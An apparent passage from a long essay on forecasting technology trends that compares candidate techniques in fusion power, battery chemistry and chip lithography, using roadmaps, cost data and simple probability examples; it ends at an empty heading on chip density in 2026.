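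SPARC is the private machine closest to a gain above 1. It is a compact tokamak with unusually strong superconducting magnets. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building it in Massachusetts and raised another $1 billion in July 2026 (Proctor 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). The company traces the design to Alcator C-Mod, an MIT tokamak that made its record run on 30 September 2016 (Graziano 2026, *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power*). SPARC's stated mission is a gain of at least 2, though its designers hope for much more. By Wurzel and Hsu's formula, a plant with a gain of exactly 2 would generate about 16 percent less electricity than it uses.

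Helion has a contract to supply Microsoft from a plant due in 2028. It had planned to show net electricity in 2024 with a machine called Polaris, but Polaris only began operating at the end of that year. Helion's design recovers energy directly from the magnetic field, so it may not need a gain above 1. Wurzel and Hsu calculate that a gain of 0.5 could be enough if a plant recovered 95 percent of its energy as electricity and put it back with 90 percent efficiency.

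The Fusion Industry Association (2024) expected scientific proof of concept in the mid-2020s and working pilot plants in the early 2030s. By late August 2026, NIF was still the only machine to have achieved net fusion energy, according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* by Commonwealth's Shankland (2026). The proof of concept is running late, and the pilot plants depend on it.

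### Obstacles that most designs share

Grouping the two dozen designs by their assumptions, as with the Alzheimer's drugs, makes the list look much shorter. In the 2025 survey, 36 of the 50 companies that named a fuel had chosen deuterium and tritium. Those 36 all face two problems that better plasma confinement would not solve.

The neutrons carry off about 80 percent of the energy. They knock atoms out of place in the surrounding metal, making it brittle and radioactive, and nobody has a test source that matches the neutrons from a working plant. The other problem is tritium, which decays with a half-life of 12 years. The world's civilian stock is a few tens of kilograms, and a plant selling a gigawatt of electricity would burn well over 100 kilograms a year. The plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Each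 fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons will escape or hit something else, so the lithium blanket needs extra materials that multiply neutrons. Nobody has run a blanket that replaces all the tritium a plant uses.

In the 2026 survey, companies' main long-term worries were materials that resist neutrons, power efficiency and tritium supply. They could avoid most of the neutrons by using deuterium and helium-3 as fuel, but by Wurzel and Hsu's figures, that fuel needs a triple product 48 times higher than deuterium and tritium to break even. Hydrogen and boron produce almost no neutrons, but in the same model they do not break even at any temperature.

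Cost is another obstacle that all the approaches share. However a plant confines its plasma, it needs shielding, remote maintenance and, in most designs, steam turbines, and it must sell electricity at a price customers will pay. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain as one of three equally important requirements, along with economics and public acceptance.

Other obstacles each affect only one family of designs. The current in a tokamak can collapse suddenly and damage the machine. Stellarators avoid this but need magnets with very precise and awkward shapes. A laser plant would have to hit several cheap targets every second, while NIF fires about once a day at most and its targets are costly. Nobody has yet shown that pinches and plasma rings can hold heat for long enough at high temperatures. A long list does help with these obstacles, because current collapses in tokamaks would not hold back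 laser fusion.

One advance can also help several fusion designs. The *Review of commercial nuclear fusion projects* (2023) reports that new superconducting tapes have overcome earlier limits on performance. Stronger magnets made from these tapes would help tokamaks, stellarators and mirrors.

### Was the problem money?

Many fusion researchers blame the delays on a lack of money. One expert told Gizmodo that "progress is going to be made in proportion to resources and funding". Researchers usually cite a 1976 plan by the US energy research agency, which laid out five possible budgets. The plan projected a demonstration plant between 1990 and 2005 under the four larger budgets, and none under the smallest, which kept funding flat. Actual spending fell below even the flat budget.

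The history of the machines supports this up to a point. The triple product stopped rising when governments stopped building bigger tokamaks. Congress cut the magnetic fusion budget by about a third in 1996, TFTR closed the next year, and Alcator C-Mod closed in 2016 on the day it set its record. A trend that depends on larger machines will stall if nobody funds them, however good the designs are.

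But the 1976 dates were estimates by people who were asking for the money, and nobody tested them. Projects that did get funding have also been late. NIF cost about $3.5 billion and missed its ignition target by ten years because the fuel capsules did not implode as the computer models had predicted. ITER's members first planned to switch it on in 2016. They kept paying, but defective parts and design changes still delayed it by years.

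Total private investment in fusion has risen from $1.9 billion in 2021 to $14.24 billion, but the share of companies expecting grid power in the 2030s has hardly changed. If fusion had lacked only money, the expected dates should have moved earlier. This evidence is still early, because half of the money arrived in the last two years and large machines take longer than that to build.

The new money is also concentrated. Four companies raised just over half of the latest year's total, and 17 have now raised over $100 million each (Stanciuc, 2026, *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each*). In 2025 the median company thought it needed about $700 million more to build its first plant. Together the companies needed $77 billion, eight times what the whole industry had raised. Most of the 56 need outside money to carry out their plans.

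Lack of money probably explains a good part of the pause after 1997. But it is another obstacle that the candidate techniques share, and a forecast date that depends on funding nobody has promised is no more reliable than one that depends on unsolved physics. Money also can't shorten every step. To learn how a wall withstands five years of neutrons, engineers need a strong enough neutron source and then years of exposure.

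### Eventual success and success by a date

NIF has shown that a controlled fusion reaction can release more energy than its lasers deliver, and several families of magnetic confinement devices have improved by factors of thousands without hitting a known physical limit. With so many approaches and no deadline, someone will probably generate net electricity from fusion eventually. It is much less certain that the electricity will be cheap enough to compete.

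Predicting a date is different, because the steps come one after another. A company has to reach a high gain, make its tritium, find a wall that lasts, and then license, build and run a plant. Having more companies makes it more likely that one gets through the early steps quickly, but they all still have to wait for the steps they share.

Made-up but plausible numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the tritium and materials problems are solved in time for a plant by 2035, and that, if they are, each of 20 independent companies has a 10 percent chance of supplying the grid by then. The chance that at least one does is 0.3 × 0.88, or about 26 percent. Doubling the list to 40 companies raises it only to 30 percent. Now suppose that by 2060 the shared problems have a 90 percent chance of being solved and each company then has a 30 percent chance of its own.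 The chance that at least one of the original 20 succeeds is then about 90 percent, so the same list supports a confident forecast for 2060 but not for 2035.

Turchi's joke gives a rough check that uses no physics. Suppose the time left is equally likely to be longer or shorter than the time already spent. A simple rule then puts the chance of success within the next t years, after T years of trying, at t/(T + t). After about 75 years of fusion research, that is 11 percent by the end of 2035 and 24 percent by 2050. NIF's results, better magnets and $14 billion are good reasons to go higher, but not high enough to match the three-quarters of companies that expected to be supplying the grid themselves by 2035. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026) casts doubt on commercial fusion arriving even within 10 to 20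 years.

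## Finding the technique that carries the trend: batteries

Fusion power has no incumbent, so a forecaster can study only the candidates. Batteries have had a strong incumbent since 1991, when Sony began selling lithium-ion cells. Researchers have since proposed many replacements, and most never reached the market, yet batteries became about thirty times cheaper. Anyone who expected prices to fall because a new kind of battery would take over predicted the trend correctly but didn't foresee that lithium-ion would carry it.

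### The lithium-ion cell and its two trends

A lithium-ion cell has two solid electrodes in a liquid electrolyte. The negative electrode, or anode, is usually graphite. The positive one, or cathode, is a compound of lithium with metals such as cobalt, nickel, manganese or iron. When the cell supplies power, lithium ions leave the anode, cross the electrolyte and lodge inside the cathode, while electrons travel through the outside circuit. Charging reverses both flows. IBM researchers Winfried Wilcke and Ho-Cheol Kim explain in IEEE Spectrum's *An Electric Car Battery That Will Get You From Paris to Brussels* that a cell's capacity depends on the volume and mass of its electrodes, because the ions need solid material to lodge in. Energy density is the energy a battery stores per litre or per kilogram.

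Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, combined the most reliable price records they could find. They found that the inflation-adjusted price of cells per kilowatt-hour had fallen by about 97 percent since 1991. From 1992 to 2016 it fell by an average of 13 percent a year, halving every five years. Energy density improved more slowly. Between 1991 and 2018, the best cells on sale went from about 200 to over 700 watt-hours per litre, and from about 80 to over 250 watt-hours per kilogram, which is a little over 4 percent a year by weight.

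Carmakers and power companies buy packs, which contain many cells plus a casing, wiring and controls. The average pack price fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, or 16 percent a year, according to Colin McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF). In 2026 it rose 5 percent to $117, only the second rise since BNEF's records began in 2010, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026).

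BNEF had forecast that battery prices would fall 3 percent in 2026, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). Prices rose instead because of strong demand for grid storage, more expensive materials, new Chinese tax policies and American tariffs. Evelina Stoikou, who leads BNEF's research on battery supply chains, told Kothari in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that such shocks typically don't change the path of prices over five or ten years. The price is still 92 percent below its 2010 level after adjusting for inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). A list of candidate batteries would not have helped predict the rise, since none of its causes had to do with how well the candidates worked.

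### The expected replacements

Five techniques have appeared on most lists of what might come after the standard lithium-ion cell:

| Candidate | What changes | Attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium–air | Lithium metal reacts with oxygen from the air | Very high energy per kilogram | The electrolyte breaks down, and the air needs cleaning |
| Lithium–sulphur | Lithium metal reacts with sulphur | Light, cheap cathode | Sulphur compounds dissolve in the electrolyte |
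| Magnesium | Magnesium ions carry the charge | Two charges per ion instead of one | The ions move slowly through the cathode |
| Solid-state | A solid replaces the liquid electrolyte | Less fire risk, and room for a lithium-metal anode | Solid layers lose contact and are costly to make |
| Sodium-ion | Sodium ions replace lithium ions | Abundant, cheap raw material | Less energy per kilogram |

Lithium–air promised the largest gain in energy storage. Argonne National Laboratory's *Predictive Materials Modeling for Li-Air Battery Systems* estimated that it could hold five to ten times as much energy as lithium-ion per unit of weight.

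The list is less varied than it looks. Lithium–air, lithium–sulphur and the most ambitious solid-state designs all need a lithium-metal anode. When the cell recharges, the lithium tends to grow branching spikes called dendrites, which can reach the cathode and cause a short circuit. The method used for the Alzheimer's drugs would put these three largely in one group.

### Two programmes that set out to replace lithium-ion

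IBM began its Battery 500 Project in 2009 to develop a lithium–air battery that could take a car 500 miles (800 kilometres) on one charge. In *Battery 500*, a conference talk on the project, Swanson (2011) warned of "enormous technical challenges" and noted that published cells had reached only small fractions of the theoretical limit. In 2012 IBM nevertheless planned to have a working prototype by the end of 2013, according to Scientific American's *Second Wind*.

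IBM's measurements showed why the cells were failing. Early cells released far less oxygen while charging than they had taken in while supplying power, because much of it was attacking the electrolyte. Quartz's *Two big labs step back from the most promising next-generation battery* reports that by 2014 Wilcke, the project's director, had come to favour sodium–air, which stores less energy but is more stable. IBM said it was still working on both.

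In 2016 Wilcke and Kim described lithium–air cells that lasted 200 cycles. A car with a 500-mile range would need about 400 over its lifetime, and the cells reached 200 only because the researchers limited how deeply they discharged them. Most of the cells also ran on dry oxygen. A car battery would need equipment to remove water and carbon dioxide from the air, and the weight of that equipment would cancel some of the battery's advantage. Wilcke and Kim hoped for about 800 watt-hours per kilogram in a finished cell and thought commercialisation was years away. Ten years later, nobody sells a lithium–air battery for cars.

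The US Department of Energy set up the Joint Center for Energy Storage Research at Argonne in 2012 with $120 million. Its goal was to develop batteries within five years that stored five times the energy at a fifth of the cost. The centre dropped lithium–air, one of its first projects, in early 2014. Kevin Gallagher, a manager there, told Quartz that "the penalty of using gaseous reactions overwhelmed any advantage." The centre continued with other candidates, including magnesium and lithium–sulphur. In 2018 the department renewed its funding for five more years, with more emphasis on basic materials research. No battery that meets the original goal has gone on sale.

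Lithium-ion has meanwhile met the cost targets of both programmes. The centre wanted car batteries at $100 per kilowatt-hour, about $140 in today's money, and the average electric-car pack now costs $104. Cells cost $200 to $300 when Wilcke and Kim wrote that the price had to fall to $100 or less. Cells for electric cars averaged $78 in 2026.

Wilcke and Kim also expected electric cars to remain mostly niche products until an affordable battery could give them a range of 800 kilometres (500 miles). They thought this would require at least twice the energy density of lithium-ion. In 2021 the Lucid Air, an expensive lithium-ion car, passed 500 miles in the official American range test. By 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids, nearly all with much shorter ranges.

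A replacement has to beat the lithium-ion batteries on sale when it arrives. If lithium-ion prices fall by 13 percent a year, a battery that costs a fifth of today's price and arrives in five years will cost 40 percent as much as lithium-ion. If it arrives in ten years, it will cost about 80 percent as much, and after eleven and a half years it will have no price advantage. A fivefold advantage in energy per kilogram would last longer, since lithium-ion would need nearly 40 years to improve that much at its past rate.

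### What made lithium-ion cheaper

Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, worked out where the savings came from. They studied the 18650 cell, a cylinder slightly larger than an AA battery, and compared its typical design in 1995–2000 with that in 2010–2015. For each period they estimated the amounts and prices of the materials, the share lost in production and the size of the factories. The cost of making a cell fell from about $810 to $210 per kilowatt-hour, and they divided the fall among its causes:

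| Cause | Share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|
| More charge stored in the same volume | 38% |
| Cheaper cathode materials | 18% |
| Other cheaper materials and parts | 21% |
| Larger factories and other savings outside materials | 14% |
| Using more of the cathode's capacity | 9.5% |
| Less waste in production | 2% |
| Larger foil area, which raised costs | −2.5% |

The first cause was a collection of small changes. Manufacturers fitted about 40 percent more cathode material into each cell, partly by using thinner foils and thicker coatings, and each gram held nearly 30 percent more charge. Cathode materials became cheaper partly because manufacturers replaced some of the cobalt with nickel, manganese or aluminium. If the effects of the causes add up, the cost would still have fallen to about $440 without any gain in stored charge.

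Ziegler and colleagues then sorted the same savings by the kind of effort behind them. Research and development accounted for about 54 percent, larger scale for nearly 30 percent, and learning from routine production for 2 percent. The other 14 percent had mixed or outside causes, such as metal prices. Chemistry and materials science alone accounted for about half of the savings. Ziegler told MIT News that research was still the biggest contributor after the batteries went on sale, when some analysts had expected it to matter less.

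So the research that carried the trend was on lithium-ion itself. Like cells of the late 1990s, those of the early 2010s had graphite anodes, with much the same voltage and nearly always the same lithium salt in the electrolyte. A survey of techniques for replacing lithium-ion would have missed almost everything in the table.

Old cost data are scarce, so the share from factories and other savings outside materials could be anywhere from 1 to 26 percent. The comparison ends in 2015 and covers only cells built for high energy density, so it leaves out the chemistry that has since done much to lower prices.

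### The return of iron phosphate

That chemistry is lithium iron phosphate, a cathode material that John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas reported in 1997. It contains no cobalt or nickel, lasts for many charge cycles and rarely catches fire, but it stores less energy per kilogram. Most carmakers outside China preferred nickel-rich cathodes because they gave a longer range.

Around 2020, Chinese manufacturers began placing iron-phosphate cells directly into the pack instead of grouping them into modules first. This saved space and weight, which recovered some of the lost range. Tesla moved its standard-range cars to iron phosphate in 2021, and by 2024 the material had nearly half of the world market for electric-car batteries. In 2026 iron-phosphate cells cost an average of $58 per kilowatt-hour and packs $88. Samsung SDI, a Korean company, planned to start making the cells in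 the United States in the third quarter of 2026, according to Colthorpe's *Samsung SDI on track with US LFP cell production* (2026).

For batteries, having a portfolio of techniques did help the trend. Battery makers could choose from several cathode materials with different drawbacks. In 2025 the Democratic Republic of Congo limited its cobalt exports and battery metals became more expensive. Pack prices still fell by 8 percent, partly because buyers were switching to iron phosphate, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). Iron phosphate was an old candidate that had seemed second-best, but it became the cheapest option once prices mattered more than range.

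Ziegler and Trancik suggested in 2020 that batteries for the electricity grid might get cheaper faster than others, because their weight and size matter less. They based this on a study of what had slowed progress in existing batteries, and it did not depend on a new type of battery. Grid batteries are now the cheapest kind in BNEF's survey, at $89 per kilowatt-hour, even after their price rose 23 percent in 2026.

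### Sodium-ion and solid-state cells in 2026

Of the five candidates in the first table, sodium-ion has come closest to competing on price. A sodium-ion cell works the same way as a lithium-ion cell, and manufacturers can make it on similar equipment. CATL, the world's largest battery maker, introduced one in 2021 that stored 160 watt-hours per kilogram, and planned to have a basic supply chain by 2023. It didn't announce a version for mass production, at 175 watt-hours per kilogram, until 2025. In September 2026 another Chinese company, Hithium, launched a sodium-ion cell for grid storage (Colthorpe, *Hithium unveils 20,000-cycle sodium-ion cell and 4MWh BESS*, 2026). Hithium promises that the cell will last 30 years.

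BNEF first included sodium-ion cells in its price survey in 2026, when they cost an average of $80 per kilowatt-hour in China, 38 percent more than iron-phosphate cells. The gap depends on the price of lithium. Argus Media (2026) reports that sodium-ion typically becomes the better buy for cheaper uses when lithium carbonate stays above 150,000 yuan a tonne, about $21,600. Expensive lithium raises the cost of every lithium-ion design, whatever its cathode, as happened when raw material costs rose sharply in 2022. Sodium-ion is most likely to succeed when lithium is expensive, so although it costs more now, it protects the price trend against an obstacle that the other candidates share.

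Solid-state cells have a worse record of arriving on schedule. In 2017 Toyota planned to sell cars with them in the early 2020s, but by 2023 it had moved its target to 2027 or 2028. Some Chinese companies sell an intermediate version that keeps a little liquid in the electrolyte. In 2024 the carmaker Nio began renting out a pack whose cells store about 360 watt-hours per kilogram, far more than the best cells of 2018. The problem is its price. Nio's president said in 2023 that the pack cost about as much as an ET5, one of the company's cheaper cars.

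### Does the trend need a replacement?

A forecaster can sort the candidates on any list into replacements, which do the incumbent's job in a different way, and improvements, which change one part and keep the rest. Lithium–air is clearly a replacement. A silicon anode is an improvement, because it can go into a cell with an existing cathode and electrolyte. Solid-state cells are mostly improvements, since they keep the lithium ions and usually the cathode, though they require new factories. Sodium-ion is somewhere in between. BNEF's list of what could drive the next price falls contains silicon and lithium-metal anodes, solid-state electrolytes, new cathode materials and new manufacturing processes, according to TaiyangNews' *BloombergNEF* (2025). Nearly all of these are improvements to the lithium-ion cell.

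The two kinds need different calculations. A replacement usually has to solve several problems at once. Lithium–air needed a stable electrolyte, a lithium anode free of dendrites, an efficient cathode and a light air cleaner. If each had an independent 50 percent chance, the chance of getting all four would be about 6 percent. The candidates on a list of replacements therefore tend to have low odds, and the list helps only if at least one succeeds.

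Improvements can add up, so the forecaster should ask how many will work. Suppose each possible improvement independently has an even chance of working, cuts the price by 10 percent if it works, and can be combined with all the others in the same cell. To continue the past trend, the price must halve in five years, which takes seven successes. A list of ten gives only a 17 percent chance of seven or more, but a list of twenty gives 94 percent. A long list is much better evidence here than in the case of replacements, provided the improvements can be combined. Many can't be, because a cell has only one main cathode material, for example, so ten new cathodes give ten chances at a single improvement.

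The incumbent can still run out of room to improve, which a forecaster can check part by part. Graphite can hold at most 0.372 ampere-hours of charge per gram, and by Ziegler and colleagues' figures the anodes of the early 2010s already held 0.361. Cells also went from using about 84 percent of the cathode's capacity to about 95 percent, which left at most another five points to gain. Past gains from these two sources are therefore a poor guide to future ones. Graphite's limit is why silicon and lithium metal anodes are on BNEF's list, and a forecaster should give more weight to progress on those anodes than to another new graphite recipe.

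Replacements can still matter, and lithium-ion may not have won on merit alone. Ziegler and colleagues warn that markets tend to favour the incumbent and can lock in a technology too early. A new chemistry starts with small factories and little production experience, and it competes with one that has had decades to build up scale and experience. Some better batteries may have failed for that reason. But for a forecaster the effect is the same, because an advantage from scale also helps to keep the incumbent's trend going. Chip makers, too, have extended their incumbent technology far past the point where many people expected it to stop.

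Before counting replacements, a forecaster should estimate how long improvements to the incumbent can sustain the trend. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that these improvements alone keep battery prices falling at the required rate for ten years, and a 20 percent chance that a replacement does so if they don't. The probability that the trend continues is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. Doubling the replacements' chance raises this only to 0.82. If improvements had just a 10 percent chance, the same doubling would raise the trend's probability from 0.28 to 0.46, and the forecaster should give most of their attention to the list of replacements.

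## Replacing a technique that runs out: chip density and lithography

Chip makers had a harder problem than battery makers because the technique behind their trend was nearing a physical limit. Around 2000, they had a published list of possible replacements.

The trend is Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number was doubling every year and expected this to go on for at least ten years. According to Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, Moore revised the forecast in 1975. The number had risen about 65,000-fold, and he attributed a factor of 640 to larger chips and finer structures and a factor of 100 to cleverer design. He thought cleverer design could add only another factor of four, so he expected the number to double every two years from then on. Intel's processors kept close to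 that pace, going from 275,000 transistors in 1985 to 3.1 million in 1993 and 140 million in 2004.

### How light prints a circuit

Chip makers print circuits by lithography. A machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and a lens projects a smaller image of it onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film called resist. Engineers measure how fine the pattern is by its half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next. The smallest half-pitch a machine can print is

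process factor × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and it can't exceed 1 in air. The process factor covers everything else, including the resist, the mask and the angle of the light. Engineers have lowered it with many small tricks, but it can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. At that limit the formula gives:

| Light | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Smallest half-pitch (nm) |
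|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet, in air | 193 | 0.93 | 52 |
| Fluorine laser, in air | 157 | 0.93 | 42 |
| Deep ultraviolet, through water | 193 | 1.35 | 36 |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10 |
| Extreme ultraviolet, high aperture | 13.5 | 0.55 | 6 |

Cutting the half-pitch by 30 percent roughly halves the area of a circuit, which doubles the density. In 2001, factories were printing a half-pitch of 130 nanometres, mostly with 248-nanometre light, and were about to switch to 193-nanometre light. Engineers could already calculate from the formula that 193-nanometre light in air would not print a half-pitch below about 50 nanometres.

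### Roadmaps and red cells

American chip companies drew up their first joint roadmap in 1992, and in 1998 they invited the industry associations of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. The result was the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS, which looked 15 years ahead. 839 experts volunteered for the 2001 edition.

The experts assumed that the trend would continue and worked out what it would require. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001) required the half-pitch to fall to 90 nanometres in 2004, 65 in 2007, 45 in 2010, 32 in 2013 and 22 in 2016. Long tables listed the matching requirements for masks, resists, wiring and so on. A white cell meant that manufacturers already had a solution and were refining it, a yellow cell that they knew of one, and a red cell that nobody knew of one fit for manufacturing.

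Most of the red began within five years, and people in the industry called it the "Red Brick Wall". The 1999 edition put the wall at 2005, but two years later the experts thought the industry might hit it as early as 2003. They warned that the industry might meet some red targets late, using a method nobody had yet proposed, and might never meet others.

Red boxes were a poor sign that progress would stop. Solid State Technology's *Executive Millennium Report* (2000) noted that earlier editions had contained them too. Kyu followed one target, the area of a memory cell, through successive editions. In 2001, the first red box for this target was 12 years away. Engineers knew a solution by 2007. By 2013, the target was no longer red, and the cell area planned for that year was within 15 percent of the figure set in 2001.

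The roadmap also listed "potential solutions" for each problem. Its editors stressed that the lists were incomplete sets of examples and that including a technique did not mean endorsing it. A forecaster who counted the entries and concluded that one would work was using the lists in a way the editors had warned against.

### Seven replacements for 193-nanometre light

The lithography chapter of the 2001 ITRS listed seven options for the 65-nanometre half-pitch due in 2007. Five have their own entries in the table below, and the other two, both forms of electron lithography that used a mask, share one. The table also includes imprint because the experts added it in 2003. The early dates for 157-nanometre light come from ASML, the Dutch machine maker, as Solid State Technology reported them. Those for electron projection and extreme ultraviolet come from NISTEP, a Japanese government policy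 institute, and the rest are the first dates in the ITRS.

| Candidate | How it prints | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157-nanometre light | As before, with a shorter wavelength | 2003 | Dropped by 2005 |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | Mirrors in a vacuum focus 13.5-nanometre light | 2008 | Volume production in 2019 |
| Electrons through a mask | A beam of electrons replaces light | 2006 | Dropped by 2005 |
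| Ion projection | A beam of charged atoms replaces light | 2007 | Dropped by 2003 |
| X-ray | X-rays cast a shadow of a mask held close to the wafer | 2007 | Dropped by 2003 |
| Maskless writing | Beams draw the pattern directly on the wafer | 2007 | Still a candidate in 2013 |
| Imprint | A mould stamps the pattern into the resist | 2013 | Still a candidate in 2013 |

The favourite was 157-nanometre light, because it required the least change. Resor (2002), in *Higher NA, complex RET are stretching optical lithography to the limit*, expected it to print 45-nanometre features by 2007, and expected EUV to follow in about 2009. Resor also wrote that problems with lenses and mask covers were holding 157-nanometre light back. The lenses needed very pure calcium fluoride crystals, which were hard to make and polish. Each mask also needs a pellicle, a thin transparent cover that keeps dust off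 it, and 157-nanometre light darkened the usual materials. In two and a half years, DuPont's researchers had tried more than 58 candidate polymers in 300 formulations, all of which faced this same obstacle. Their best pellicle lasted for several wafers, but it needed to last about a hundred times longer.

The more radical candidates all faced bigger obstacles. Their masks were nothing like the existing ones, and nobody knew how to make a pellicle for any of them. Each needed its own machines, resists, masks and measuring equipment, all ready at the same time. The ITRS experts doubted that the industry could pay to develop several technologies at once, and called for an international effort to narrow the options. EUV also had a problem with its light source. Resor reported that researchers had worked on similar sources for 30 years, originally for X-ray lithography, and that the hot plasma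 kept destroying the electrodes.

### Water and repeated patterning

Levinson (2002), in *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap*, wrote that the industry would need a new kind of lithography at 45 nanometres "without some invention" that significantly changed the way it used light. Almost at once came the invention of filling the gap between the lens and the wafer with water, a method microscope makers had used since the nineteenth century. Water bends light more than air does, so the numerical aperture can rise above 1. For printing, 193-nanometre light in water is equivalent to 134-nanometre light, which is better than 157-nanometre light.

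Immersion, as engineers call this, does not appear in the 2001 roadmap or in Resor's June 2002 review. It is in the 2003 edition of the ITRS, whose experts wrote of its "recent emergence". Semiconductor Digest's *Will new technical solutions help lithographers in the future?* (2004) compares that edition with the 2002 update and counts novel techniques among the largest differences. Immersion therefore probably first appeared in the 2003 edition, although the 2002 update might have included it.

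The industry changed its mind quickly. *Optical lithography solutions for sub-65-nm semiconductor devices* (Jasper, McClay and colleagues, 2003) still described 157-nanometre light as the main development path for ASML's machines. That February, Nikon showed a plan that included immersion versions of both its 193- and 157-nanometre machines (Semiconductor Digest, *SPIE Microlithography Report*, 2003). In May, Intel decided to skip 157 and stay with 193 for its 2007 generation, though equipment companies had spent billions on 157 (Berniker, *Intel Skipping Over Lithography Tool Generation*, 2003).

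In January 2004 industry leaders met in Los Angeles and chose 193-nanometre immersion from seven contenders. IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing* (2004) called this the conservative choice, because it required much smaller factory changes than the others. By August an industry symposium had found nothing to prevent its use at 65 nanometres in 2007, according to *193 nm Immersion Litho Continues to Pass Industry Scrutiny, Symposium Finds* (2004). Semiconductor Digest's account of the 2005 roadmap shows that the experts no longer expected to use 157-nanometre light or electron beams with masks.

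With water immersion, a single exposure could reach only a little under 40 nanometres. To go further, chip makers printed every other line and then the lines in between, a method called double patterning that the 2007 ITRS included. The formula still applies to each exposure, but the finished pattern is twice as fine as the pattern from either exposure alone. Later versions repeated the process to divide the spacing by four. Chip makers used these methods through the 22- and 14-nanometre generations that Intel introduced in 2012 and 2015.

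Repeated patterning required more masks and more steps, and created more chances to misalign the layers. Intel's 10-nanometre process, which relied heavily on it, reached volume production in 2019, about three years late. Other companies have gone further without EUV. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which export controls prevent from buying EUV machines, has made 7-nanometre chips with immersion lithography and repeated patterning.

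EUV entered volume production in 2019, at TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in Korea. Engineers solved the source problem by firing a powerful laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. In 2002 Resor expected EUV to take about seven more years, but it took 17, or 2.4 times as long. That ratio is well within the range of the fusion delays.

### How well the list forecast the outcome

A forecaster who read the list in 2001 and predicted that density would keep rising would have been right. But chip makers reached 65 nanometres with 193-nanometre light, which the experts had not listed for that size. Of the seven options they did list, none was in use by the list's target date, and one was used later.

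The experts were also consistently wrong about when lenses and ordinary ultraviolet light would run out:

| Year of forecast | When a replacement would be needed | Expected wait (years) | Actual wait, to 2019 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 (as Resor recalls it) | 2004 | 6 | 21 |
| 2001 (ITRS) | 2010 | 9 | 18 |
| 2003 (ITRS) | 2013 | 10 | 16 |

They underestimated the incumbent every time, though by less as the limit came closer. Some individuals did better. In 2000 ASML's chief scientist, Bill Arnold, told Solid State Technology that it was "not inconceivable" to make 35-nanometre devices "with lenses and photons". This proved possible, though Arnold had a commercial interest in that view and wrongly expected 157-nanometre light to be used to make them.

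The list also left out the technique that worked. Thermal diffusion was similarly missing from the bomb programme's list, so such lists may often omit a useful candidate. A forecaster can allow for such omissions. Suppose that in 2001 there was a 50 percent chance that at least one listed replacement would be ready by 2010, a 40 percent chance that engineers could stretch the existing light that far, and a 20 percent chance that an unlisted technique would work by then. If these are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.76, compared with 0.5 for the list alone.

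Lists of new transistor designs did much better than the list for lithography. *Future roadblocks and solutions in silicon technology as outlined by the ITRS* (Arden, 2003) describes five designs that might take over when the ordinary flat transistor could shrink no further. At least three went into production. Intel began straining the silicon to speed up its transistors in 2003, and in 2012 it introduced the FinFET, whose channel stands up like a fin so that the gate can control it from several sides. Other companies built transistors on very thin silicon films. The list did contain the flat transistor's successor, although the roadmap had suggested about 2007 for designs like the FinFET, five years too early.

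The likely reason is that a new transistor shape can use most of the existing factory, whereas an electron projector would have needed a new supply chain. The same difference between improvements and replacements appeared in batteries. Immersion was also an improvement, since it kept the lasers, the masks and most of the resist chemistry. EUV was the only real replacement on the 2001 list to succeed, and it took the longest.

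### The rising cost of each doubling

The trend continued, but it took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Density grew at a steady 35 percent or so a year, while the output of each researcher fell by about 7 percent a year. At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort every ten years to stay on the trend. The exact figure is uncertain because companies also spend research money on things other than density, but the effort has clearly grown enormously.

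Equipment has also become more expensive. According to Kyu, the cost of a chip factory doubled about every four years and reached $14 billion in 2015. Resor thought an EUV machine would have to cost about $40 million to compete with ordinary lithography. The machines that went into production cost well over $100 million each, and the newest high-aperture ones cost nearly $400 million.

Few companies can afford this. At the start of the century, more than twenty companies made chips at what was then the leading edge, 130 nanometres. GlobalFoundries, one of the last to drop out, stopped developing its 7-nanometre process in 2018, which left TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Canon and Nikon had both planned to sell EUV machines, but only ASML does.

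In 2001 the ITRS experts wrote that most people in the industry found it hard to imagine affording such cost increases for another 15 years. The industry as a whole afforded them because demand for chips grew and the remaining companies each sold far more. A forecaster in 2001 would have needed to predict that revenue growth as well as the technology, and lists of lithography techniques contained no information about revenue.

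### Density in 2026

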